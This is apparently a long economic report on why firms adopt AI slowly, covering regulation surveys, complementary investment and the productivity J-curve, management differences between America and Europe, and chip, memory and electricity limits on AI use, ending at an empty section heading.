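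*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the exercises than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam without it. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers did about as well on the exam as those who had never used AI. These results suggest that schools could ban only the chatbots that give answers. Banning both kinds would also avoid the harm, but students would lose whatever help the hints could give during practice.

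### How managers react to regulation

Firms may hold back from AI because of what they think the law requires, even if it doesn't forbid anything. Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019), in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, surveyed 1,245 American managers in healthcare, transport and retail at businesses with at least 50 employees. They randomly gave each manager one of five short texts about AI. Four described regulation, while the control text mentioned concerns such as bias and safety but no law. When asked in how many business processes they would adopt AI in the next year, from none to ten or more, the managers gave an average answer of 3.4.

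A text about a proposed general AI law reduced this number by 0.55, or 16%. The table shows the effect of each text compared with the control. Small firms are those with annual revenue below $10 million.

| What managers read about | Change in planned processes, all firms | Small firms | Large firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general AI law | −0.55 | −19% | −11% |
| Their industry's regulator | −0.39 (unclear) | −16% | −3% |
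| Laws that already apply to AI | −0.62 | −21% | −10% |
| A data privacy law | −0.44 | −21% | −2% |

All four effects were statistically significant among small firms, but none was among large firms. This makes sense if legal advice costs every firm about the same, because large firms can spread that cost over more sales. But the estimates are imprecise, and for most of the texts the gap between small and large firms could be due to chance.

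Managers reacted at least as strongly to laws already in force as to a proposed one. Ordinary rules on negligence and discrimination already applied to their AI, so reading about these rules can only have made managers more aware of their legal costs, not raised those costs. Repealing AI laws would leave this obstacle in place, while stating clearly who is responsible for what might reduce it. Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers’ choices?* makes a similar case for clearer rules in each sector. It also notes that every text about regulation made managers attach more importance to safety, so they may not have thought through some of the plans they dropped.

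The experiment measured managers' intentions in a survey that took about seven minutes, before ChatGPT was released. A manager who drops a hypothetical project after reading a paragraph might keep a real one that saves money. Managers who read about regulation did not clearly reduce their total AI budgets. At small firms, those who read about the general law moved almost 6% of the budget into planning, mostly from staff training, which could slow adoption later.

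### Rules on the models themselves

A rule on an AI model affects everyone who uses it, unlike a rule for one industry, such as a rule on prescribing in medicine. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Hospitals, banks and software firms lost access at the same time, regardless of the rules in their own industries. The models became available again on 1 July, 19 days later.

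An executive order that month also called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the best models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice.

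A short review does little harm to users. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a 30-day delay shortens the time horizon of the models available to users by about 17%. A six-month delay would shorten it by about two thirds. The review lets the government look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, before a model reaches millions of people. That benefit is hard to judge because the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November.

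Unpredictable withdrawals of AI models may cost firms more than a fixed wait. If the government can withdraw a model without notice, a firm that builds its customer service on that model has to keep a second supplier ready. This makes switching to AI more expensive even if the government never withdraws another model.

The EU's AI Act attaches duties to "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit scoring and marking exams. Developers have to manage risks, check their data, document the system and make human oversight possible, and firms that use the system have to assign people to oversee it. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 the European Parliament and member states agreed to delay them until 2 December 2027, or until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The technical standards that set out how developers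 can comply were not ready in time.

The high-risk duties have not begun, so they can affect Europe's current use of AI only if firms are holding back in anticipation. Some may be, since European firms cited legal and privacy worries among their reasons for not using AI.

The eventual cost will depend heavily on the size of the developer. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that compliance and outside checks would cost roughly €9,000 to €14,500 for a high-risk system worth €170,000, or 5% to 9% of its price. But a developer without a quality-management system would first have to set one up, which a supporting study put at €193,000 to €330,000. That setup cost would add at most 2% to the price of each system if spread over a hundred of them, but it would exceed what a start-up earned from selling its first.

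## Why are firms slow to gain from AI they already have?

Regulation is a much smaller barrier to AI in factories than in hospitals. In a 2021 US Census Bureau survey, only about 1% of plant managers named uncertainty about regulation or industry standards as a barrier to AI, while 43% named cost and 28% had trouble finding a use for AI, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*. The AI itself is often a small part of that cost. Most of the rest is complementary investment, the spending on data, training and redesigned work that a technology needs before it pays off. Firms that use AI without this investment usually gain little.

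### What a firm has to change

AI can only use information it can reach. A manufacturer may keep a machine's maintenance record in a spreadsheet and its fault reports on paper, while only one engineer remembers why it broke down last year. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* that factories with cloud computing and forecasting software used more AI. Factories with a lot of older on-site computing did not, so past spending on computers doesn't necessarily make a firm ready for AI.

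Generative AI needs less preparation than machine learning on a firm's own data. In *Who Adopts AI?*, Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues (2026) linked surveys of Danish firms to official staff records. About half of the firms used generative AI by 2024, often through cheap public tools, while machine learning on their own data took more investment in data systems and technical staff. Among firms that already used AI, the larger and more digitised ones used more kinds of it, but staff education made little difference.

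Firms also divide work into steps that suit people. Suppose an insurance claim needs three hours of work but takes twelve days, because it waits at four desks for someone to read it or approve a payment. If AI cuts the work to one hour, the insurer saves two hours' pay, but the customer still waits nearly twelve days. To pay customers sooner, the insurer has to remove some of these steps, which means changing who may approve a payment.

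American police departments had a similar experience with computers. Silicon Continent's *What explains heterogeneity in AI adoption?* describes Garicano and Heaton's study of nearly all these departments between 1987 and 2003. Departments that only bought computers solved no more crimes. Those that also adopted CompStat, a system that maps crimes and holds local commanders accountable for them, raised the share they solved by 3.2 percentage points. Better-led departments may have been more likely to choose CompStat, so it may not explain the whole increase.

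Checking AI's output takes time too. If a person needs h minutes for a task, checking takes c minutes and the AI gets a share e of tasks wrong, the average time per task with AI is

c + e × h

With h at 60, c at 15 and e at 10%, this comes to 21 minutes, a large saving. If checking takes 50 minutes, the total rises to 56, and the AI is barely worth using. Cutting errors from 10% to 1% only reduces the 21 minutes to 15.6, because someone still checks every task. If the firm then checks one task in ten, the average falls to 1.6 minutes, but nine tasks in every thousand go out wrong. That error rate may be acceptable for internal summaries but not for large payments.

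The managers who would have to make these changes may have little reason to do so. They face the disruption this year, but may have moved to another job before the gains arrive. If their standing depends on how many people they manage, using AI to do the same work with fewer staff can lower it. Employees may hide a tool that halves their work if they expect to be given more work once others find out. Caution can also be sensible for the firm, because a late adopter can learn from others' mistakes.

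Finally, preparing to use AI can cost too much for a small firm. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* describes a 2024 study of computer vision, AI that interprets images. In the study's example, a bakery's five bakers each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. A camera system could save about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to build. The study made the same comparison for 414 tasks across the American economy. Only 23% of the pay for work that computer vision could do went to work worth automating. That share would rise to as much as 88% if suppliers sold each system to a whole industry at competitive prices.

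The 23% is now out of date. General-purpose models can interpret photographs for well under a cent each, so many firms no longer need to train their own system. Even at a full cent each, 200 photographs a day would cost the bakery about $730 a year. Where a general model is accurate enough, the 88% is probably closer to the truth today. But the bakery would still have trouble saving the $14,000, which is the pay for 0.3 of a job spread over five people. It gains only if somebody works fewer hours or the bakers can do something useful with the time.

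Small firms can afford AI more easily than they can afford to adapt it. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 American financial executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. The median firm with fewer than 500 employees expected to spend $12,500 on AI in 2026, compared with $300,000 for the median larger firm. Small firms planned to spend an average of 24% of their AI budgets on building or customising systems, and large firms 31%. At those shares, the median small firm would have about $3,000 for this work and the median large firm about $93,000.

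### Why factories took decades to benefit from electricity

Economists in the 1980s wondered why computers had done so little for productivity. In *Computer and Dynamo*, the economic historian Paul David compared computers with the electric generators, or dynamos, of a century earlier.

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes what factories had to change. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long metal shafts under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows along the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

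From the 1880s, some factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. Later, owners gave each group of machines its own motor, and eventually they gave each machine one. They could then arrange the machines in the order the work required, and stop one without stopping the rest. They could also build lighter buildings, because the ceiling no longer had to carry the shafts.

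In a passage quoted in Faster, Please's *The dynamo the computer and ChatGPT*, David says the delay happened because it was unprofitable to replace factories that still worked. Suppose a steam factory costs 100 a year to run and an electric one 80, and either costs 30 a year to build. Someone without a factory chooses electricity, at 110 a year instead of 130. But the owner of a steam factory has already paid for the building, so keeping it costs only 100 a year, which is less than the 110 for a new electric one. That owner waits until the old factory wears out or the running cost of an electric one falls below 70.

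Electric motors overtook steam around 1920 and provided 78% of the power for factory machinery by 1929. Output per hour in American manufacturing grew by 1.3% a year before 1919 and 3.1% a year afterwards. Other changes, such as the assembly line, contributed too. But output per unit of capital, which had halved between 1879 and 1919, rose by about half in the next ten years. That rise fits David's account, because a better layout gets more out of each machine.

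A firm that gives its staff a chatbot and keeps its old procedures is like the mill with one motor. But it should be able to reorganise sooner than the mill could, because procedures and software are easier to replace than a factory.

### The productivity J-curve

A firm that reorganises may look less productive at first. Suppose 100 workers each produce one unit a year. For two years, ten of them stop producing to prepare data and rewrite procedures for AI. The new process then raises everyone's output by 15%.

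| | Workers on redesign | Units produced | Measured output per worker | Output per worker, counting redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Years 1 and 2 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Year 3 onwards | 0 | 115 | 1.15 | 1.15 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% because the firm's accounts do not count the new process its workers built as output. It then jumps by 28%, which overstates the improvement. Economists call this dip and recovery the productivity J-curve.

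The firm gives up 20 units over the two years and then gains 15 a year, so it recovers its investment after 16 months of using the new process. But if a new generation of AI forces it to start again after one year of gains, it loses five units in each three-year cycle.

The dip can also include real losses. If the new process keeps breaking down and the remaining 90 workers produce only 85 units instead of 90, the five-unit shortfall is waste rather than investment.

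### Early losses in American factories

McElheran and colleagues found both a dip and a recovery in American manufacturing. They studied AI that predated ChatGPT, such as systems that inspect products by camera or forecast sales. In the 2021 survey, they scored each plant on how much AI it used and compared otherwise similar plants. A score one standard deviation higher went with 1.33% lower productivity, measured as output relative to labour, equipment and other inputs.

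A second method gave a loss of 44%. This estimate applies to plants that would not have used AI heavily if they had lacked AI expertise. They made up about 3% of the sample, and McElheran and colleagues do not regard the result as typical. The method also assumes that AI expertise affects productivity only through the use of AI. It implies a loss of about $11 million a year, roughly the profit of an average plant, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

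McElheran and colleagues also found a recovery in separate data on about 55,000 firms. Greater use of AI between 2012 and 2017 was associated with a fall in productivity of around 2%. But from 2017 to 2021, the firms that used AI increased their jobs, sales and output per worker faster than other firms. The later figures cover only firms that survived, so they overstate the gains an average adopter could expect. The researchers also did not know exactly when each firm adopted AI, so they could not tell how long the fall in productivity lasted.

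Some of the early losses came from real disruption. Plants that adopted AI built up more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. Productivity fell most at plants at least 25 years old, which also dropped some useful management practices. Their front-line staff reviewed performance figures less often, and fewer of them knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues estimate that the loss of such practices explains about half of the fall in these plants' productivity. AI may have displaced an established way of learning from workers before the plants had an equally good replacement.

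### Management and the gap between America and Europe

*Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 21,000 workers in the United States and six European countries in January and February 2026. Of the Americans, 43% used generative AI for work, compared with 32% of the Europeans. Americans used it for 5.2% of all working hours, about twice the share in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than three times the share in Germany, France and Italy. The main AI products cost about the same in all these countries, so price does not explain the difference.

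Some of the gap exists because the countries have different workers and firms. Bick and colleagues combined this survey with an earlier one from 2025 and found that age, sex, education, occupation, industry and firm size accounted for 55% of the gap. These factors explained all of it for Sweden but none for Britain.

Bick and colleagues examined management by asking workers whether their employer rewarded good performance, promoted on merit and dealt with poor performance. Workers whose employer scored one standard deviation higher on these practices were 9.6 percentage points more likely to use AI. When the researchers also accounted for whether employers encouraged staff to use AI, nearly all of the gap in AI use between America and Europe disappeared. But employers may encourage AI because it is already useful in their line of business, so encouragement could be partly a result of high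 use.

The American factory survey gave a different result. Plants that monitored production closely used more AI, but plants that paid and promoted people for performance, and quickly dismissed or moved poor performers, used less AI. Both findings could be right. Office workers can often decide whether to open a chatbot, and rewards for results give them a reason to. A camera system on a production line depends more on whether the factory already measures what it makes.

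Dismissal laws may also slow AI through their effect on management. Silicon Continent argues that strict employment protection makes it harder to reward good workers and deal with poor ones, the practices that Bick and colleagues linked to AI use.

### What have companies gained so far?

In Yotzov and colleagues' four-country survey, 89% of executives said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity over the past three years, and more than 90% saw no effect on employment. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026) puts the average productivity gain at 0.29%. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, with two thirds of the cut coming from reduced hiring. The survey ran from November 2025 to January 2026, so it does not reflect later progress in AI.

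Estimates of the gain depend on how researchers ask about it. When Baslandze and colleagues asked financial executives how much AI had raised output per worker in 2025, the average answer was 1.8%. The executives' separate answers about AI's effects on revenue and the number of employees implied a gain of only 0.6%. Baslandze and colleagues think the rest will show up in revenue later, noting that the gain executives reported for 2025 is close to the one implied by their revenue and staffing forecasts for 2026. But a forecast cannot confirm this, and some of the time AI saves may never lead to more sales.

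*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, estimates a much larger gain in output per worker, of 4%. It uses a European Investment Bank survey of more than 12,000 firms in the EU and the United States. Firms that are already productive may be more likely to adopt AI, so the study predicted each European firm's use of AI from the adoption rate among similar American firms. This method works only if whatever leads those American firms to adopt AI does not raise European productivity in some other way.

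The 4% is the effect on firms that adopt AI, so it should be higher than an average that includes firms without it. It came from capital deepening, meaning that workers had more equipment and software, which costs money. Firms did not cut jobs. The gains went mainly to medium-sized and large firms, and investment in software, data and training appeared to increase the gains.

| Source | What it measures | Gain in output per worker |
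|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues | Executives' estimate for the past three years | 0.29% |
| Baslandze and colleagues | Implied by AI's effect on revenue and jobs in 2025 | 0.6% |
| Baslandze and colleagues | Executives' direct estimate for 2025 | 1.8% |
| Bick and colleagues | Working time saved in the US, early 2026 | 2.3% |
| *AI adoption, productivity and employment* | Effect on EU firms that adopt AI | 4% |

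Bick and colleagues also found that US industries where the share of workers using AI was ten percentage points higher had 3.7 points more productivity growth between 2019 and 2025, relative to their earlier trends. If AI caused all of this, the 43% of Americans who use it would have raised national productivity by about 16%, far more than the 2.3% of working time they report saving. Most of the link therefore probably has other causes, such as strong growth in industries that happen to suit AI.

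Very large companies have a similar gap between use and results. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, used a language model to score what America's largest listed companies wrote about AI in their annual reports. They found that 21% used AI in production or more deeply in 2025, up from 5% in 2022, and two thirds of these were technology firms. Profit margins fell and then rose with deeper adoption, but revenue per employee did not differ. The law bars firms from misleading investors in these reports, but they can still choose what to emphasise.

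### Why do trials show larger gains?

Access to an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-support staff by 15% in a study that Tsipursky (2026) cites in *AI Is Changing Work More Slowly Than Leaders Expected*. Company-wide gains are usually much smaller, partly because most work does not yet involve AI. The American workers whom Bick and colleagues surveyed used AI for 5.2% of their working hours and said it saved them 2.3% of their working time, or about 27 minutes for each hour they used it.

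Researchers also tend to run trials where AI is likely to help. Customer-support staff, for example, handle many similar requests, and their employer already has records of earlier conversations to train the AI on. A trial may leave out what the firm spent on preparing that data, or on earlier projects that failed.

Speeding up one task does not always help a firm sell more. If AI helps a sales team write twice as many proposals but the legal department can review only as many as before, the extra proposals wait. Employees may also use the time saved to do the same work more carefully. Customers might value that improvement, but it can be absent from output figures.

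Workers can also misjudge how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but thought the tools had made them 20% faster. AI has improved greatly since then, so the slowdown may no longer hold, but the trial is still a reason to be careful with surveys that rely on workers' own estimates.

### Could firms adapt faster this time?

People have taken up generative AI much faster than factories took up electricity. Electric motors took nearly forty years from their first use in factories to overtake steam, while generative AI reached 43% of American workers just over three years after ChatGPT's release. Many workers could start at once because they already had a computer and an internet connection, and the basic versions were free. But most still use it for only a small part of the working week.

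AI agents could also do some of the complementary investment. Much of it is programming that suits them well, such as connecting databases, converting old files and writing tests. If agents did half of the redesign work in the J-curve example, the firm would invest 10 units instead of 20 and recover its investment in eight months instead of 16. Agents can also check each other's output, although two similar models may make the same mistake.

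New firms can avoid much of the redesign by organising their work around AI from the start. Existing firms have to give agents access to their systems, which creates security risks, and they need staff who understand the old process to explain its exceptions. An agent might connect an insurer's claims systems in a few days, but a manager would still have to decide which approvals to drop.

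## How far do chips, memory and electricity limit the use of AI?

A firm that has rebuilt its work around AI agents still needs chips to run them on, and in 2026 chips were scarce. Scarcity raises the running cost in the adoption condition, and it can also prevent a firm from getting the computing power it wants even if it is willing to pay. The insurer in the earlier example gained €10,000 a year while paying €20,000 for inference, so a 50% rise in the price of inference would wipe out its gain. The shortage mainly affects agents that work for hours on long documents or large programs, since most office uses of AI need too little computing for it to matter much.

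### Printing and packaging the chips

Chipmakers use light to print circuits on silicon discs called wafers. The most advanced circuits need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print with it. ASML delivered about fifty in 2025, and customers usually wait more than a year for one.

The supply of ASML's chip-printing machines does not currently limit AI, because AI chips use only a small part of what those machines can print. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% of the world's advanced wafers. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12% of advanced wafer production for processors, but more than 90% of both the advanced packaging and the high-bandwidth memory. High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and let it run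 at full speed.

AI's 12% share of wafers could grow quickly. If AI's use of wafers doubled every year and total production stayed the same, that share would reach 96% by 2028. TSMC can give AI customers some of the wafers it now turns into phone processors, and falling phone sales make this easier. Otherwise it has to build factories, each of which takes two to three years. It planned to spend up to $56 billion on capacity in 2026, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, and customers were still asking for more.

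Packaging joins the processor to its memory on a shared base. TSMC dominates this stage too, but has expanded it much faster, from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. Even with spare capacity, chips take months to produce. TSMC makes the processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about eight weeks before.

### Why memory is the tightest stage

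An AI processor is idle much of the time while data arrives from memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) shows why, using racks of 72 Nvidia chips that run Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each new token, the rack has to read the whole model, about 500 gigabytes, from memory. Each read serves all the rack's current users and takes just under a millisecond.

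The rack must also read a separate record of each user's text so far. For 8,500 tokens, that record fills about 0.28 gigabytes of memory and takes about half a microsecond to read. For 128,000 tokens, it is fifteen times as large. A user who gives an agent a long report therefore takes up memory that could have served many people with short questions.

Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory: SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Epoch AI found that memory rose from 52% of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. Memory was still the bottleneck in October 2026, when *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) used projected memory shipments to estimate how many AI chips the industry could produce.

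The same companies also make memory for phones and computers, and a gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory uses roughly three times as much wafer as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. *Your Next Phone Could Cost 30% More* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a December 2026 forecast by the market researcher IDC, according to which multiyear supply agreements and fixed orders for AI now take about half of the world's memory capacity. AI's share may be somewhat lower if other customers hold some of those agreements.

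Phone buyers are paying for this. IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise by about 29% in 2026 and another 16.5% in 2027, to $682 (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). Part of this two-year rise of about 50% comes from fewer cheap phones being sold. IDC expects sales of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to 180 million in 2027. Manufacturers will probably raise their prices by 10% to 30% in 2027.

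In the same forecast, total phone shipments fall by 14% in 2026 and 12.6% in 2027, to 953 million. Computer shipments are forecast to fall by 13.9% and then 11.2%, to 227 million, the lowest since 2005, and computer prices to keep rising into 2028. The shortage can slow the spread of AI even where data centres have enough chips, because people who cannot afford a phone or computer have no easy way to use a chatbot.

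Forecasters mostly expect memory prices to ease in 2028. *Memory price surge hits smartphones, cutting 2026 mobile SoC shipments nearly 20%* (Wang, 2026) reported in early November that prices would probably climb through 2027. Later that month the research firm TrendForce lowered its outlook for 2027. *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (すまほん!!, 2026) reports that TrendForce now expects contract prices for the main type of memory to start falling in the first quarter of 2028, with supply catching up if server shipments grow more slowly. IDC expects no relief for buyers until late 2028. Relief in 2028 is plausible because factories begun in 2025 and 2026 should open around then.

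### Data centres and the grid

A finished chip needs a building with cooling and electricity before it can be used. Researchers usually count chips in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines one as the computing power of an Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. About 16 million of them were running if a chip takes three months to install, as Epoch AI assumes. Some chips take longer. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company might end up with chips it could not plug in.

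Growth rates give a rough figure for the end of 2026. The total stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*), which suggests that about 14 million of the 20 million were sold in 2025. Sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). If sales kept growing at that rate, they would reach about 35 million in 2026 and bring the total to about 55 million. Excluding the last three months' sales, a little over 40 million would be running.

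Companies can build data centres quickly. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The largest known site is the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI estimates that it has the computing power of about 700,000 H100 chips and 1.1 gigawatts of electrical power, and that it cost about $35 billion.

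Connecting a data centre to the grid can take much longer than building it. In northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, the local utility has warned that large new sites may wait up to seven years for a connection. Some companies avoid the wait by burning gas on site, but the makers of large gas turbines already have orders for years ahead.

At the end of 2025, OpenAI used 1.9 gigawatts to run about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That is 1.1 kilowatts each, so the world's 40 million would need about 44 gigawatts. If sales keep growing at the same rate, about 110 million would be running at the end of 2027. OpenAI cut the power it needed per unit of computing by about 30% in 2025. With another cut of that size worldwide, those 110 million would draw about 85 gigawatts, some 40 more than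 now. The United States added roughly 50 gigawatts of generating capacity of all kinds in 2025, much of it solar panels that produce nothing at night.

For now, electricity is more likely to delay particular sites than to limit the whole AI industry, though it could limit the industry once memory becomes plentiful. A Stanford course page describes energy as the tightest constraint because energy capacity grows by only 15% a year while chip production grows by 45%, but the slowest-growing supply does not always run out first. AI uses a small share of the world's electricity, and AI companies can outbid other customers for more. AI already uses nearly all high-bandwidth memory, so these companies have almost no other buyers left to outbid.

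| Stage | Main suppliers | Time to add capacity | Does it limit AI in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | More than a year per order | Not yet |
| Advanced wafers | TSMC | Two to three years | Increasingly |
| Packaging | TSMC | About a year | Probably less than in 2025 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | Two to three years | Yes |
| Data centres | Cloud companies | One to two years | In some places |
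| Grid connection | Local utilities | Up to seven years | In some places |

### How AI companies ration computing power

Chips are scarce enough that even older models rent for high prices. Nvidia launched the H100 in 2022 and has replaced it twice. In mid-October 2026 it still cost $2.74 an hour in actual transactions, while the typical advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At $2.74, an H100 rented all year earns about $24,000, close to what it cost new.

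Newer chips cost more for the same computing power. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts Nvidia's B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November and its B300 at $10.85. The B200 costs about 3.5 times as much as the H100 but has only a little over twice the raw computing power. Customers pay the difference partly because the B200's larger, faster memory suits big models. The comparison is rough because these prices were measured in different ways.

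Companies that sell subscriptions at a flat monthly price can't charge heavy users more, so they limit use. Anthropic introduced weekly limits in August 2025, after finding that a few customers ran its Claude model around the clock. It has since tightened quotas at peak hours, which encourages people to move work to quieter times. GitHub, which hosts software projects, at one point stopped accepting new subscribers for its coding assistant, according to SuperDataScience, a podcast. The podcast also says that teams without reserved capacity could no longer count on getting an H100 chip on demand from the big cloud companies. This rationing hurts small firms most, because large ones can reserve capacity in advance with long contracts.

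AI companies also ration computing power among their own products. *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here* reports that OpenAI scrapped its video-generation model, and that its finance chief said the company was passing up opportunities for lack of computing power. Shortages can also delay releases. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5 first to customers paying $200 a month, because it had run out of chips to serve everyone else.

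Epoch AI estimates that the Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025, which provide about 40% of all AI computing power, could generate 20 billion tokens a second in response to short requests. Google's services were producing perhaps 130 million a second, less than 1% of that. The chips' capacity falls to 6 billion tokens a second for requests with 25,000 tokens of input, which are typical of coding agents, and to 500 million for requests with 128,000.

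Epoch AI estimated that programmers alone could demand between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. It also found that demand was growing about tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold. At those rates, demand for typical coding requests would overtake supply in about five months on the high estimate and about three years on the low one. That range is too wide to show when a shortage would begin, and the tenfold growth includes small models that need little computing. Rents and quotas are better evidence that demand for the best models has already outgrown supply.

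### How many AI workers can the chips support?

The limit that chips place on the use of AI comes down to one calculation:

AI workers = chips × output per chip × share of time in use / output one worker's tasks require

About 40 million H100-equivalents are running. Epoch AI's estimate includes about 8 million Blackwell chips, so each H100-equivalent can generate about 750 tokens a second for typical coding requests, or roughly 60 million a day. OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 for research and half to serve customers. If the whole industry does the same, and the chips that serve customers are busy 80% of the time, 40% of all capacity is in use serving customers.

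The number of output tokens an AI would need to do one worker's tasks is the hardest part to estimate. Meta employees each used about a million output tokens a day. Some Apple engineers may spend up to $300 a day on AI, which buys about 5 million output tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. These workers still do part of the job themselves, so an AI that did the whole job might need more.

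With 5 million tokens a day, the chips could support

40 million × 60 million × 0.4 / 5 million = 192 million AI workers

The table shows how far this changes with other assumptions.

| Length of requests | 1 million tokens a day | 5 million | 25 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens of input | 3.2 billion | 640 million | 130 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 960 million | 190 million | 38 million |
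| 128,000 tokens | 80 million | 16 million | 3 million |

The highest figure is a thousand times the lowest, although all nine figures assume the same chips and model. The best models are also bigger than Kimi K2.6. OpenAI charged 7.5 times Kimi K2.6's price for output from GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is profit. If so, a GPT-5.5 worker needs nearly four times as many chips, and the number of workers falls from 192 million to about 50 million.

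Prices suggest that even this estimate may be too high. A B200 that costs $9.52 an hour and runs at Epoch AI's estimated speed would produce a million output tokens on typical coding requests for about $1.50. Moonshot charges about $12 for the same work. Moonshot may have worse chips, and it has costs besides chips, but an eightfold gap suggests that real systems produce less than the estimate.

Li and Bye reached similar figures with a different method. They estimated how many chips could be built with the memory shipped from 2025 to 2027, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run at once. Today's best agents, running day and night on those chips, would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time workers. If only 40% of that capacity served customers, the range would be 56 million to 280 million. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model, the same chips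 could run 1.9 billion agents, which would match the hours of 8 billion workers. An hour of an agent's time may produce more or less than an hour of a person's.

The number of AI workers can grow without any new chips. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Chips have also become better at running models. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

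If inference became nine times cheaper and nothing else changed, the same chips could support 1.7 billion AI workers instead of 192 million. But firms that pay less per token may let an agent try ten solutions instead of one, have a second agent check them, and give both the full history of a project. If each AI worker's token use also rose 25-fold, the chips could support only about 70 million. This might not be a loss, since firms would presumably use that many tokens only if the work got better.

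The world has about 3.6 billion workers, so 50 million or even 190 million AI workers could not take over most jobs. But Americans use AI for only about 5% of their working hours, mostly for tasks much lighter than an engineer's. A shortage of chips is therefore only a small part of the reason an insurer or a hospital has not started using AI, but a much larger part of the reason a software company cannot run as many agents as it would like.

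### Export controls and AI use in China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the limits several times. It also restricts sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and the Netherlands has never let ASML sell its extreme ultraviolet machines there. Chinese chipmakers therefore have trouble replacing the chips that Nvidia is not allowed to sell in China.

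The United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Per person, America has received about thirty times as much as China. In the central case above, America's share would support about 140 million AI workers and China's about 19 million. But American data centres also serve customers abroad, and Chinese companies rent chips in other countries. Some of the gap would exist even without the export controls, because American cloud companies spend far more on chips.

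Smuggling closes little of the gap. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that trade data suggest $3 billion worth of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia. Anthropic alone spends about that much on computing in a month.

Export controls on chips have not stopped Chinese companies from building good models. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 scored close to OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 and eight points below GPT-5.5 from April 2026. The controls have not kept ordinary Chinese firms from using AI either, because a customer-service chatbot needs few chips. They should matter more as firms move to agents, which use many times more computing for each employee. The controls also give Chinese developers a strong reason to make their models cheap to run, which benefits firms elsewhere too because many of these models are free to download.

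### Towns that refuse data centres

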